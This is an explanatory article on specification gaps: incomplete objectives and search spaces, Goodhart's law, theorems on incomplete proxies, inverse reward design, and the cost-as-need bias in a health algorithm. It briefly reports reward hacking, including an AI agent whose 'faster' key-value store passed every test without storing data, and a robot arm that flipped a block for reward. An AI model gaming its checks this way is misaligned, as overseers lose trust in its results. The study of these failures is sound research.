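# Specification gaps: whether an AI system's objective or search space captured what matters

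## What a specification gap is

A specification gap is a difference between what people told a system to optimize, search or answer and what they needed from it. The system can follow its instructions without error and still return an inferior result, because the instructions left out something that mattered, ruled out the best option, or had a second meaning that nobody noticed.

Suppose a town wants a new fire station. A planner lists five plots of council land and uses a program to find the one with the shortest average drive to the town's houses. The program computes the averages correctly and returns plot C, at 6.1 minutes. A disused rail depot half a mile from plot C has an average drive of 4.8 minutes, but the railway owns it and the planner listed only council land. Plot C is the right answer to the planner's question, but the town gets a worse site than it could have had.

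Average driving time is the objective here, the quantity that a system has to maximize, minimize or predict. In machine learning, where a program picks up patterns from data, the objective is a mathematical function, and training adjusts the program's internal numbers to improve the function's value. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, point out that designers typically have to write down a simplified version of what they want. This version is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. Driving time is itself a proxy for lives and houses saved. The label, which is the recorded quantity that a predictive model learns to reproduce, is often a proxy too. Rudner and Toner describe an Amazon tool that rated job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. The aim was to find strong applicants, but the tool learned from the résumés of people the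 company had already hired, so it favoured applicants who resembled them and marked down résumés with phrases like "women's chess club captain".

The search space is the set of options a system can consider, whether or not it looks at each one. For the planner's program, it was five plots. An unmentioned feature is something that matters to the outcome but does not appear in the objective, such as a level crossing that closes twice an hour. The question as posed is the literal wording ("which of these five plots?"), and the question as meant is what the people asking wanted to know ("where should the station go?").

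Many of these systems are language models, programs that developers train first to predict the next word in very large amounts of text and then to follow instructions. An AI agent is typically a language model running in a loop with tools. It writes code or runs an experiment, reads the result, and tries again, often until some check passes.

### Four places where a gap can arise

The objective may omit something that matters or replace it with something else. Average driving time, for example, omits the nursing home at the edge of town, whose residents cannot get out by themselves. In health care, medical cost has been used as a measure of medical need. An omission is not always harmful. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward covers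 only the attic and the bedroom, the kitchen may stay dirty, but the reward never reverses the owner's preference between two cleaning plans. If the reward covers only the attic, it does reverse a preference, because the robot scores 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner values at 1 and 2. Roughly, an omission is safe when the missing items together matter no more than any single item that remains. A theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives conditions under which optimizing an incomplete objective makes the true outcome arbitrarily bad.

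*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' division of replacement into misweighting (using the right features with the wrong weights), ontological errors (using a different feature in place of the intended concept) and scope errors (measuring the right feature over too small an area or too short a time). The UK's liver allocation score may have a scope error because of its five-year limit.

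The search space may exclude a whole class of options, as the planner's list excluded land that the council did not own. Materials researchers similarly limited their search to perfectly ordered crystals. The risk is probably general in science, since people usually define the search space. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI's successes have come on problems that humans stated well, with a defined problem space and constraints fixed in advance.

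A search may also never visit part of the space it is allowed to explore. If the program can choose any parcel in town but can move only from one parcel to a better neighbouring one, it may never reach the parcels across the river. Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, left a narrow peak out of the starting data for two AI research agents, and both sampled the peak's region less often than random search did.

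Finally, the wording can allow a reading that nobody intended. "Closest to the houses" might mean closest by road or in a straight line. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Prioritize VIP traffic", which a networking team and a billing team may understand differently. The mathematical version is a misformalization, a formal statement of a problem that does not match what the problem's author intended.

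### Why checking the answer does not reveal the gap

Checking plot C against the objective means computing the five averages again, which gives the same results. None of the averages accounts for the rail depot.

Krentsel and colleagues put this in general form for software. An evaluator E, which may be a test suite, a reviewer or a formal proof, accepts a program P when P meets the written requirements R under a model M of the conditions in which the program will run:

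E(P, R, M) = pass

That expression leaves out I, what the users want, and W, the world in which the program will actually run. The requirement gap is the difference between R and I, and the model gap is the difference between M and W. A perfect proof shows that P meets R in every situation M allows, but it cannot show that R matches I. There is no authoritative written version of I to compare R with, because any attempt to write one produces another R.

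Krentsel and colleagues use a key-value store, a simple database that files each value under a name, as their running example. An AI system asked to make one faster raised its throughput about sixfold, and the resulting program passed every correctness test but did not store the values. The benchmark used predictable values, so the program regenerated them on demand. The requirements did not include keeping what clients put in the store, and the researchers admit that they had not thought of this requirement.

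Ten reviewers with the same requirements and the same model of the world will examine a program more thoroughly than one, and they may catch ordinary bugs, but they bring no new evidence about what the requirements omit. That evidence has to come from the people who want the program or from watching it in use. Some small, closed domains are exceptions. For a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, R can state the desired output exactly and M can cover every possible input, so a proof can establish that the output is always correct, though it doesn't cover power consumption or timing.

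### Why more computing power does not close it

A faster computer will not find the depot, because the program can only choose among the five plots, however long it runs. Extra computation can help when a search has neglected a region it was allowed to explore, but only if something directs the extra steps there.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use a standard decomposition from statistical learning theory that makes the limits plain. The shortfall of a trained model, compared with the best conceivable one, is a sum of three parts:

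shortfall = optimization error + estimation error + approximation error

Optimization error arises when the search stops before finding the best option available to it. Estimation error comes from learning from a finite sample, and approximation error arises when the best option lies outside the set the model can represent. More computing power directly reduces optimization error, while estimation error calls for better data and approximation error for a larger set of options. But all three are measured against the objective as written, so a system could reduce them all to zero and still be optimizing the wrong objective.

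Sometimes a better optimizer makes results worse. A machine translation model assigns a probability to every possible output sentence, and a search procedure looks for the most probable one. Ordinary procedures keep only a handful of candidates at a time and often miss it. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built an exact search that always finds it, and ran it on 2,169 English sentences for translation into German. The ordinary search, with ten candidates, missed the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences and scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The exact search scored 2.1, and for 51.8% of the sentences the most probable output was empty. The ordinary search had hidden this defect in the objective by often failing to find the most probable output. Requiring translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source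 didn't fix the problem, because many of the most probable ones were then only 0.3 to 0.5 times the source's length.

The usual name for this pattern is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Strathern's from 1997, as Parker, Parsons and Azevedo note in *Goodhart's Law*. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it:

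- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest score also picks lucky noise.
- Extremal: very high scores occur under unusual conditions, where the old link between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: someone acts on the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal, like a teacher who changes the grades.
- Adversarial: other people, with aims of their own, exploit the measure.

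The regressional effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is mild. Options with high scores are still better than average, just less good than they look.

The harm from optimizing a proxy depends on its error, meaning the proxy minus the goal. Maier and colleagues summarize recent mathematical results in which the outcome depends on how often extreme values occur. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, strong optimization still helps. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimization first becomes useless and then harmful. They consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI. That seems stronger than the results warrant, since the proofs cover particular families of distributions and, as they acknowledge, nobody can inspect the relevant errors in advance. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026)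 gives a counterexample to blanket pessimism about proxy errors, in which a proxy overstates the true value of every option by the same constant and still ranks them all correctly.

### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers of science encountered the problem of choosing from an incomplete list of options well before AI researchers did. Inference to the best explanation means believing whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. Bas van Fraassen objected in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that this practice can only rank hypotheses that somebody has already thought of, so the winner "may well be the best of a bad lot". To conclude that the winner is probably true, a person must already believe that the set probably contains the truth, and the ranking gives no grounds for that belief.

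Van Fraassen considers three replies. The first is that humans have a natural knack for hitting on the right range of hypotheses. He answers that evolution rewarded traits for past success, while a new theory has to succeed in the future. The second is that scientists have to choose something. He agrees, but says that circumstances can only force people to act on the best available option, not to believe that it is a good one. If a princess must open one of several doors, with tigers behind all but one, her opening the third reveals very little about her confidence. The third reply is only that explanatory power makes a hypothesis more likely to be true. He argues that countless unformulated theories would explain the evidence equally well and that most of them must be false, so our favourite is probably false too. He concedes that he thinks he knows what is wrong with this argument, but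 maintains that it works against the rule on the rule's own terms.

Later defenders tried to answer the objection. Peter Lipton proposed comparing a hypothesis with its own negation, since the two together cover every possibility. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, replies that this comparison would favour almost any hypothesis. In a ransacked house, for example, "a burglar broke in" explains the broken lock, whereas "it is not the case that a burglar broke in" explains nothing. Jonah Schupbach argued that a form of inference is not at fault when people apply it to bad inputs. Dellsén rejects this defence, and for present purposes it concedes the point, because the same defence would apply to the planner's program and the town would still lack its depot. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, has a more promising answer, which allows the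 inference only to people who already have certain justified beliefs about the set of easily available explanations. For the fire station, the planner would need some reason, independent of the five averages, to think that the five plots include a good one.

The parallel is closest for gaps in the search space. Van Fraassen was writing about truth, whereas a town may only need a station that is good enough. If the town has a standard, such as eight minutes, it can at least tell that plot C meets that standard.

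### Errors of execution and reward hacking

If the program had added up the driving times wrongly, that would have been an execution error, because the system would have failed to do what it was told. In that case the system needs fixing, and checking against the objective is the right way to find the fault. Execution errors and specification gaps can look alike from the outside, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that investigators should trace each failure to the specification, the learning, the execution or some interaction among them before they blame the objective. The unvisited region is a borderline case. It reflects an execution error if the search skipped options it was supposed to examine, but a gap in the search rule if the search followed the rule and the rule never led there.

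Reward hacking is narrower than a specification gap. Skalse and colleagues define it as occurring when optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true objective. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead of stacking it. The specification gap was the missing requirement that the red block sit on the blue one, and the reward hack was the flip. The key-value store that stored nothing is a similar case. Both can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as the search is strong enough to find the loophole.

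The program that chose plot C had a sound objective and did not exploit it, but its list of plots was incomplete. Its answer looks exactly like the one it would have given with a complete list. Anyone watching the robot arm can see that something has gone wrong, but a person checking the fire station report for signs of cheating would find none.

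## What theory predicts when an objective leaves something out

Most of the theory deals with the reverse of the fire station problem, where the system can consider every option but its objective omits something that people value. Features often compete for the same money, time or attention, and a system that maximizes some of them will take resources from the rest, even if nothing in its objective rewards damaging them.

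### The model and its first theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates its model with a website that recommends content. The website's designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, they tell the system to maximize revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, the total value of the four features rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. Whichever two features the designers choose, the total eventually falls below its starting level.

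The general model describes the state of the world as a list of n numbers, one for each feature that people care about. It has four other parts:

- True utility depends on all n features and rises with each of them.
- The proxy depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those.
- A cost function also rises with every feature, and a state is feasible only if its cost stays within a limit.
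- Each feature has a lower bound, below which it cannot fall.

The system moves through feasible states towards the highest value of the proxy, and it can take any route. The first theorem is that if the system settles in a state, every feature left out of the proxy is at its lower bound there.

The proof starts with a system that has settled in a state where a feature the proxy omits is still above its lower bound. Reducing that feature slightly leaves the proxy unchanged but frees resources, which can be used to slightly increase a feature the proxy includes. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value, so the system had not reached the maximum.

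This argument holds only if every feature uses some of the shared budget. If the website could maintain community well-being without reducing revenue or engagement, the proof would give no reason to expect well-being to fall. The argument also requires that small trades between features be possible. A planner choosing among five plots cannot give up a little of one feature for a little of another, so the theorem does not apply to the fire station. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that a feature at its lower bound is not always a loss, because the best feasible state may have it there too.

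### A worked example

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). A state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither feature is negative. True utility is x + y, but beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, with a true utility of about 6.64. The proxy is highest at the far right of the feasible region, where y = 0 and 2^x = 19, so x and true utility are both about 4.25.

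Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), with a true utility of 6. The system can first raise x without touching y, until it reaches the cost limit. After that it can raise x only by lowering y:

| y | Largest feasible x | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Utility rises from 6 to 6.58 and then falls to 4.25. Each unit of beauty the system gives up adds less happiness than the one before, and the last adds only 0.08 units. The system gives it up anyway, because in the proxy any gain in happiness outweighs any loss of beauty.

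If the starting point is (2, 2), true utility starts at 4, can reach 6 on the way, and ends at the same 4.25. Optimizing the proxy still leads to a poor state, but one slightly better than if nobody had optimized anything.

### When the omission does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which the harm has no limit. The condition, which Neth calls Compactness, is that for every level of utility, the states that reach at least that level and satisfy the cost limit, ignoring the lower bounds, form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually either break the cost limit or push utility below that level. Under some technical assumptions, diminishing returns on every feature, relative to its cost, guarantee Compactness. If Compactness holds, maximizing any incomplete proxy can push true utility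 below any given level, provided that the lower bound of an unmentioned feature is low enough. The converse also holds.

Neth objects that the result depends heavily on this proviso. His example satisfies Compactness, yet optimization from (2, 2) ends in a small gain in true utility because beauty cannot fall below 0. If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would rise only to about 4.32 and true utility would end near −5.7. The theorem shows how bad things would get if the lower bounds were low, but in a given case they may not be low.

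His other objection is that Compactness excludes reasonable utility functions, namely all those with a limit to how bad things can get. In the same example, an S-shaped curve can rescale x + y to lie between 0 and 1. Every state keeps its place in the ranking, and maximizing happiness still leads to the same poor corner, but Compactness no longer holds. Compactness is probably the wrong condition, because it depends on how someone numbers the utilities and the failure does not.

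Neth proposes two replacements. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility keeps at least one feature that the proxy omits above its lower bound. Maximizing the proxy pushes all the omitted features to their lower bounds, so when Minimal Balance holds, it must miss the best state. Minimal Balance can fail. For example, suppose the feasible states are those with x + y ≤ 5 and neither feature negative, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Both true utility and the proxy are highest at x = 0 and y = 5, so omitting x does not reduce the true utility achieved.

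Actual Balance is a stronger condition than Minimal Balance. It holds if some feature the proxy omits is above its lower bound today, and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than today's. When the condition holds, fully optimizing the proxy leaves the world worse off than it started. In the worked example, Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) because no state without beauty has a utility above 4.25. It fails at (2, 2), although Minimal Balance still holds there.

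These conditions also rely less on numerical utilities. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank from better to worse.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The first theorem establishes that the unmentioned features end at their lower bounds, and Actual Balance adds only that this outcome is worse than the present. Still, people can judge whether the assumption holds without writing down the true utility function. They can ask whether any gain in the features we measure would make up for losing the unmeasured one entirely. One of Neth's examples is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. The unmeasured feature there might be the significance of the papers, and few people would accept any number of worthless papers in exchange for the work the department does now.

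Neth also defines two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the true utility of the best feasible state minus that of the state where the proxy is highest. Actual proxy loss uses the starting state in place of the best feasible state. In the example, ideal proxy loss is about 2.40 from either starting point. Actual proxy loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2). Ideal proxy loss is the most utility worth giving up to find and maximize the true objective. If the research and measurement would use up more than 2.40 units of utility, the proxy is the better choice. Both definitions assume that a single state maximizes the proxy. If several states tie, Neth suggests using the worst of them.

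### What the theorems leave open

All these results concern the end of the process. They don't show how fast the system gets there or when true utility begins to fall, because the model places almost no restriction on the path the system takes. In the short run, a proxy can do a lot of good, as the rise from 4 to 6 in the example shows, but it can also do harm from the first step. A forecast for next year would need assumptions about how the system searches, which these theorems deliberately avoid. Neth thinks the long run matters more for AI than for most uses of proxies, because developers optimize AI systems very heavily and may deploy them very widely.

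The model also includes no uncertainty or outside events. A flood, a competitor or a change in the law could raise or lower an unmentioned feature whatever the system does.

The first theorem's proof requires the proxy to increase with the features it includes, but true utility need not depend on those features at all. The theorem therefore also covers cases where people care only about x but maximize y because the two have tended to go together, as medical need and medical cost have. If x and y draw on the same limited resources, maximizing y drives x to its lower bound, and the correlation disappears.

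The original model doesn't cover a proxy that includes every feature but gets the weights wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. If the features have a bounded range, then for any feasible state where raising any feature would require lowering another, some proxy that rises with every feature leads the system to that state or arbitrarily close to it. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent has learned to value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. One possible proxy rises with both but is highest where satisfaction has been completely sacrificed for more meals.

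In the happiness and beauty example, including both features in the proxy doesn't help if the weights are wrong enough. A proxy of 20x + y still ends at y = 0, as the proxy x did. A proxy of 2x + y, which overvalues happiness by a factor of two, ends at a true utility of about 6.47, just below the best possible 6.64. Omitting a feature does much more damage here than moderately misjudging its importance.

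Cross and colleagues also consider tests that compare the system's values with human values across many states and tolerate a small rate of disagreement. A railway junction with two switches has four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. A proxy can agree with the humans on the other three and rate the collision highest. With twenty switches there are about a million settings, and a single wrong rating can still make the proxy favor a collision. When the states form a continuum, some disastrous proxy always passes the test, however strict it is. These proofs show that bad proxies exist. As Cross and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show how often training would produce one, and the proxy in the continuous proof, which has a thin spike in value at the worst possible state, is not a natural one.

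In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption in earlier results on extreme errors that the proxy's error is independent of the goal. In the case they call benign, the goal and the error both follow bell curves, possibly correlated, and the goal varies more than the error. Among options with very high proxy scores, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks towards zero, but the goal itself keeps rising. If the goal's variance is four times the error's and the two are independent, the goal averages about 80% of the proxy score among these options. In their harmful case, very large errors are much more common than very large values of the goal, and they tend to occur where the goal is small. Selecting for the proxy then drives the goal towards zero. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when extreme errors are rarer. A vanishing correlation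 by itself is therefore poor evidence of harm, which depends on how the errors relate to the goal.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an agent that responds partly to its evaluation and partly to the designer's real goals, which it has absorbed to some degree. The paper adapts a 1991 model by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality. Any dimension the evaluation omits gets less effort than it should, but usually more than none. Suppose two dimensions matter equally, the evaluation covers one of them, the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and the real goals, and quality grows with the square root of effort. The agent then splits its effort 80 to 20 instead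 of 50 to 50, and total quality falls by only about 5%.

They expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because tools interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. If some fixed fraction of the pairs needs its own check and the budget for checks grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of quality that evaluators cover tends to zero. They also conclude that the harm grows without bound, but this requires a link between coverage and harm that their proof does not supply. They reject judging an agent's whole performance with one score because they think a single number compresses too much. That seems mistaken, because the true objective in their own model is a single number too. Whether a score is adequate depends on whether it responds to everything of value.

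*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives the minimum amount of information designers would have to give a system to make its objective safe. The result applies to a fixed objective that judges only outcomes and a system capable enough to maximize it fully. The minimum is the product of two factors. One grows as safe outcomes get rarer, because picking one out takes more information. The other grows as any particular outcome gets harder to bring about, because the designers then need to identify many safe alternatives.

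This minimum is prohibitive only under some assumptions. With a safety threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 for maximizing an arbitrary objective, and a one-in-a-billion chance that any given outcome is attainable, it comes to about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is a modest dataset. Marklund and colleagues get to millions or billions of terabytes by supposing that describing even one safe outcome might take terabytes. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. They relax this by grouping outcomes that share a value, and argue that the requirement would stay enormous, but the groups are still independent of each other. People's preferences are presumably more regular than that, so the figure is more useful as a warning about irregular preferences than as an estimate of the information needed.

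### Changing the objective along the way

One way to keep a system from sacrificing unmentioned features is to hold them constant. From (3, 3), a system that had to keep beauty at 3 would raise happiness to 3.58 and stop, for a true utility of 6.58. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under this restriction, every increase in a suitable proxy also increases true utility. But the system would have to hold many features constant that, by assumption, nobody has listed.

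The designers can also revise the proxy over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the gain in true utility from a small increase in the feature, divided by the extra resources that increase requires. At each step, the designers build a proxy from the features with the highest sensitivity, let the system run briefly, and then choose again. If the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the designers react, every step increases true utility. If the system may waste resources, only switching it off immediately is safe in the worst case.

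Combining the two remedies gives the strongest guarantee. If each new proxy contains the most and the least sensitive features and everything else stays fixed, the process converges on the best feasible state. In the worked example, the state (4, 2) lies on the cost limit. A small increase in beauty there adds as much utility as an equal increase in happiness but only a quarter as much cost, so the system would trade happiness for beauty until both reached about 3.32.

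Neth replies that anyone who could do this would hardly need a proxy. The designers must be able to measure every feature, since any of them might enter the next proxy, and must know how each one affects true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also call these requirements difficult to implement, and add that the system must not interfere with the designers' ability to change its objective.

Using several proxies at once is easier, but it doesn't help with a feature that none of them covers, and it can fail even when they cover the right things. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses systems that learn from two reward signals, one for the main aim and one that is easier to satisfy. In one experiment, the true reward gave the main signal nine times the weight of the other, but the training rules treated the two alike. The true reward rose at first, then fell towards 0.19 as the system settled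 on the easier signal. The better action would have earned 0.83.

### Stopping early

Neth's preferred remedy, "chill optimization", requires less of the designers. They build the best proxy they can, start optimizing, and stop when things get worse. Then they look for a better proxy and try again. They have to know whether true utility is rising or falling, but they don't have to measure it. On the route from (2, 2) through (4, 2), stopping when utility peaks would yield 6 instead of 4.25. Looking at near-optimal alternatives could have a similar effect here, since the proxy score at (4, 2) is only 0.25 below the maximum.

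It may be hard to tell even whether true utility is rising or falling. Harm may appear long after the optimization that caused it, and something unrelated may be making things worse while optimizing the proxy is helping. The designers must also be able to switch the system off.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a cautious early-stopping rule for systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. The rule prevented the decline in every test, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

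Marklund and colleagues prove a related result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, optimizing some proxy by some limited amount does better than the best uninformed behaviour, however little information the designers can convey. The proof doesn't show how to find that amount. Stopping early also limits the benefits, a serious drawback when the system is meant to discover something that people could not.

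### Treating the stated objective as evidence

The remedies so far accept the proxy as written and limit what the system does with it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead has the system treat the proxy as evidence about the intended objective.

In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so her reward function rewards reaching the target, allows dirt and penalizes grass. She never thought of lava, so the function doesn't cover it. A robot that follows the function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

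The alternative starts from an assumption about Alice: she probably chose a reward function that produces good behaviour, by her real standards, in the places she had in mind. In symbols,

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the true reward that a robot following the proxy would earn in the training environment, and β expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities in the light of evidence, turns this around and gives a probability for each possible true reward, given the proxy she wrote.

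The training environment contained no lava. Alice's function would have been a good choice there whether the true reward heavily penalizes lava or ignores it, so the robot learns nothing about lava from her function, though it learns a good deal about grass. To plan cautiously, it samples several plausible true rewards, scores each route by the least favourable of them, and drives around the lava.

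Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the harder tests, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numerical readings for each square. Robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that took the stated reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree, because the robot headed for a target that both sensors detected. The method did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could label lava as target before the robot reasoned about it.

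A cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an unexpected pot of gold, and suggest having the robot ask the designer instead. The set of candidate rewards must also include one close to the true reward. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), likewise requires a starting probability for each candidate and a feasible way to update it. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's work easier by allowing a separate reward for each of several environments. The system then combines these rewards as evidence about one underlying objective.

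The method works best on things that were absent when the designer wrote the objective. If the training map had contained lava and Alice's reward function had led the robot to drive through it, that would have been evidence, by the same reasoning, that she did not mind the lava.

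## Medical cost used as a measure of medical need

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which provide patients who have complicated illnesses with dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to rank the candidates. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined one widely used product. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and health systems treated the prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. The paper found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

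### How the program ranked patients

Ideally, a health system would know which patients would benefit most from a place in the program. This is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the program, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Their databases have no column for need either, and the developers therefore chose total medical spending in the coming year as the label. The study tests whether cost is a good stand-in for need, but not whether the neediest patients benefit most.

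The software's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically for enrollment. The health system referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received background information and considered whether the program would help.

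### How an accurate forecast produced a biased ranking

Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, a combination that outside researchers rarely get. The records came from one large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. Counting each patient once per year gives about 100,000 observations.

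Their test for bias asks whether patients with the same score go on to have the same average outcome, whatever their race:

E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

R is the score, Y is the outcome and E is the average. When Y is cost, the equation roughly holds. At the median score, Black patients went on to have average costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the software only against its objective of predicting cost would therefore have approved it.

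Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier research on blood pressure and blood sugar, the researchers calculated that the difference in blood pressure implies a 7.6% difference in death rates, and the difference in diabetes severity implies a 30% difference.

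Both results can be true because the hospital's patients did not get equal care for equal illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital spends $2,500 a year per condition on White patients and $2,000 on Black patients, and that the software forecasts spending perfectly. A cut-off of $10,000 then admits White patients with four conditions, but Black patients only once they have five. The software correctly forecasts $8,000 for a Black patient with four conditions, who therefore misses the cut-off.

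A better forecasting model would only have reproduced the difference in spending more accurately. Leaving race out of the inputs did not help, because the remaining inputs were enough to predict the lower spending. Sorting patients by the proxy was enough to cause the damage, and the software did not have to drive spending up the way an optimizer drives up its proxy in the theorem on incomplete proxies.

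Since every patient in the sample had insurance, lack of coverage cannot explain the spending gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to access to transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. In one trial they cite, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

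### From 17.7% to 46.5%

Black patients were sicker than White patients, with 1.90 active chronic conditions on average compared with 1.20. So although they made up about 12% of the observations and 17.7% of those above the automatic enrollment threshold, those two figures alone don't show that the software favored them.

The researchers estimated what share of patients above the threshold would be Black without the bias by simulating a series of swaps. They compared a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share above the threshold to 46.5%.

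The widely cited 46.5% figure, which the paper's abstract describes as the result of "remedying this disparity", did not come from a working algorithm. It is better read as a measure of how far the scores diverged from illness than as a forecast of what a better tool would do. The swaps used to calculate it run in one direction only, so a very sick White patient below the threshold never displaces a healthier patient above it. They also use the illnesses that the hospital recorded, which a real tool would have to predict.

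### The label audit

For a more realistic figure, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their label, which was total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
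|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

On each of the three outcomes, the best and worst models differ by at most 4.4 percentage points, so a developer comparing them on accuracy could reasonably have picked any of them. Yet the Black share of the selected group is nearly twice as high with the chronic conditions model as with the cost model.

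*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) turns this comparison into a general method. An organization first writes down the algorithm's ideal target, which is what it should predict given the decision it informs, and its actual target, which is the variable it does predict. The auditor then sorts people by score and plots the average value of the ideal target at each score, with a separate line for each group. If the lines diverge, people with the same score have different average needs depending on their group. The first remedy to try is retraining the model on a label closer to the ideal target and drawing the plot again.

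The audit needs only scores and outcomes, so a regulator can run it without seeing inside the model, an advantage that an analysis published by Brookings stresses. Finding out what the algorithm predicts is harder. In the *Playbook*'s example, the team using a "risk engine" can say only that it predicts risk, and the auditor learns from the vendor's promotional material that it predicts cost. No automated check can determine what the algorithm should ideally predict. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a reliable measure of how much care people use.

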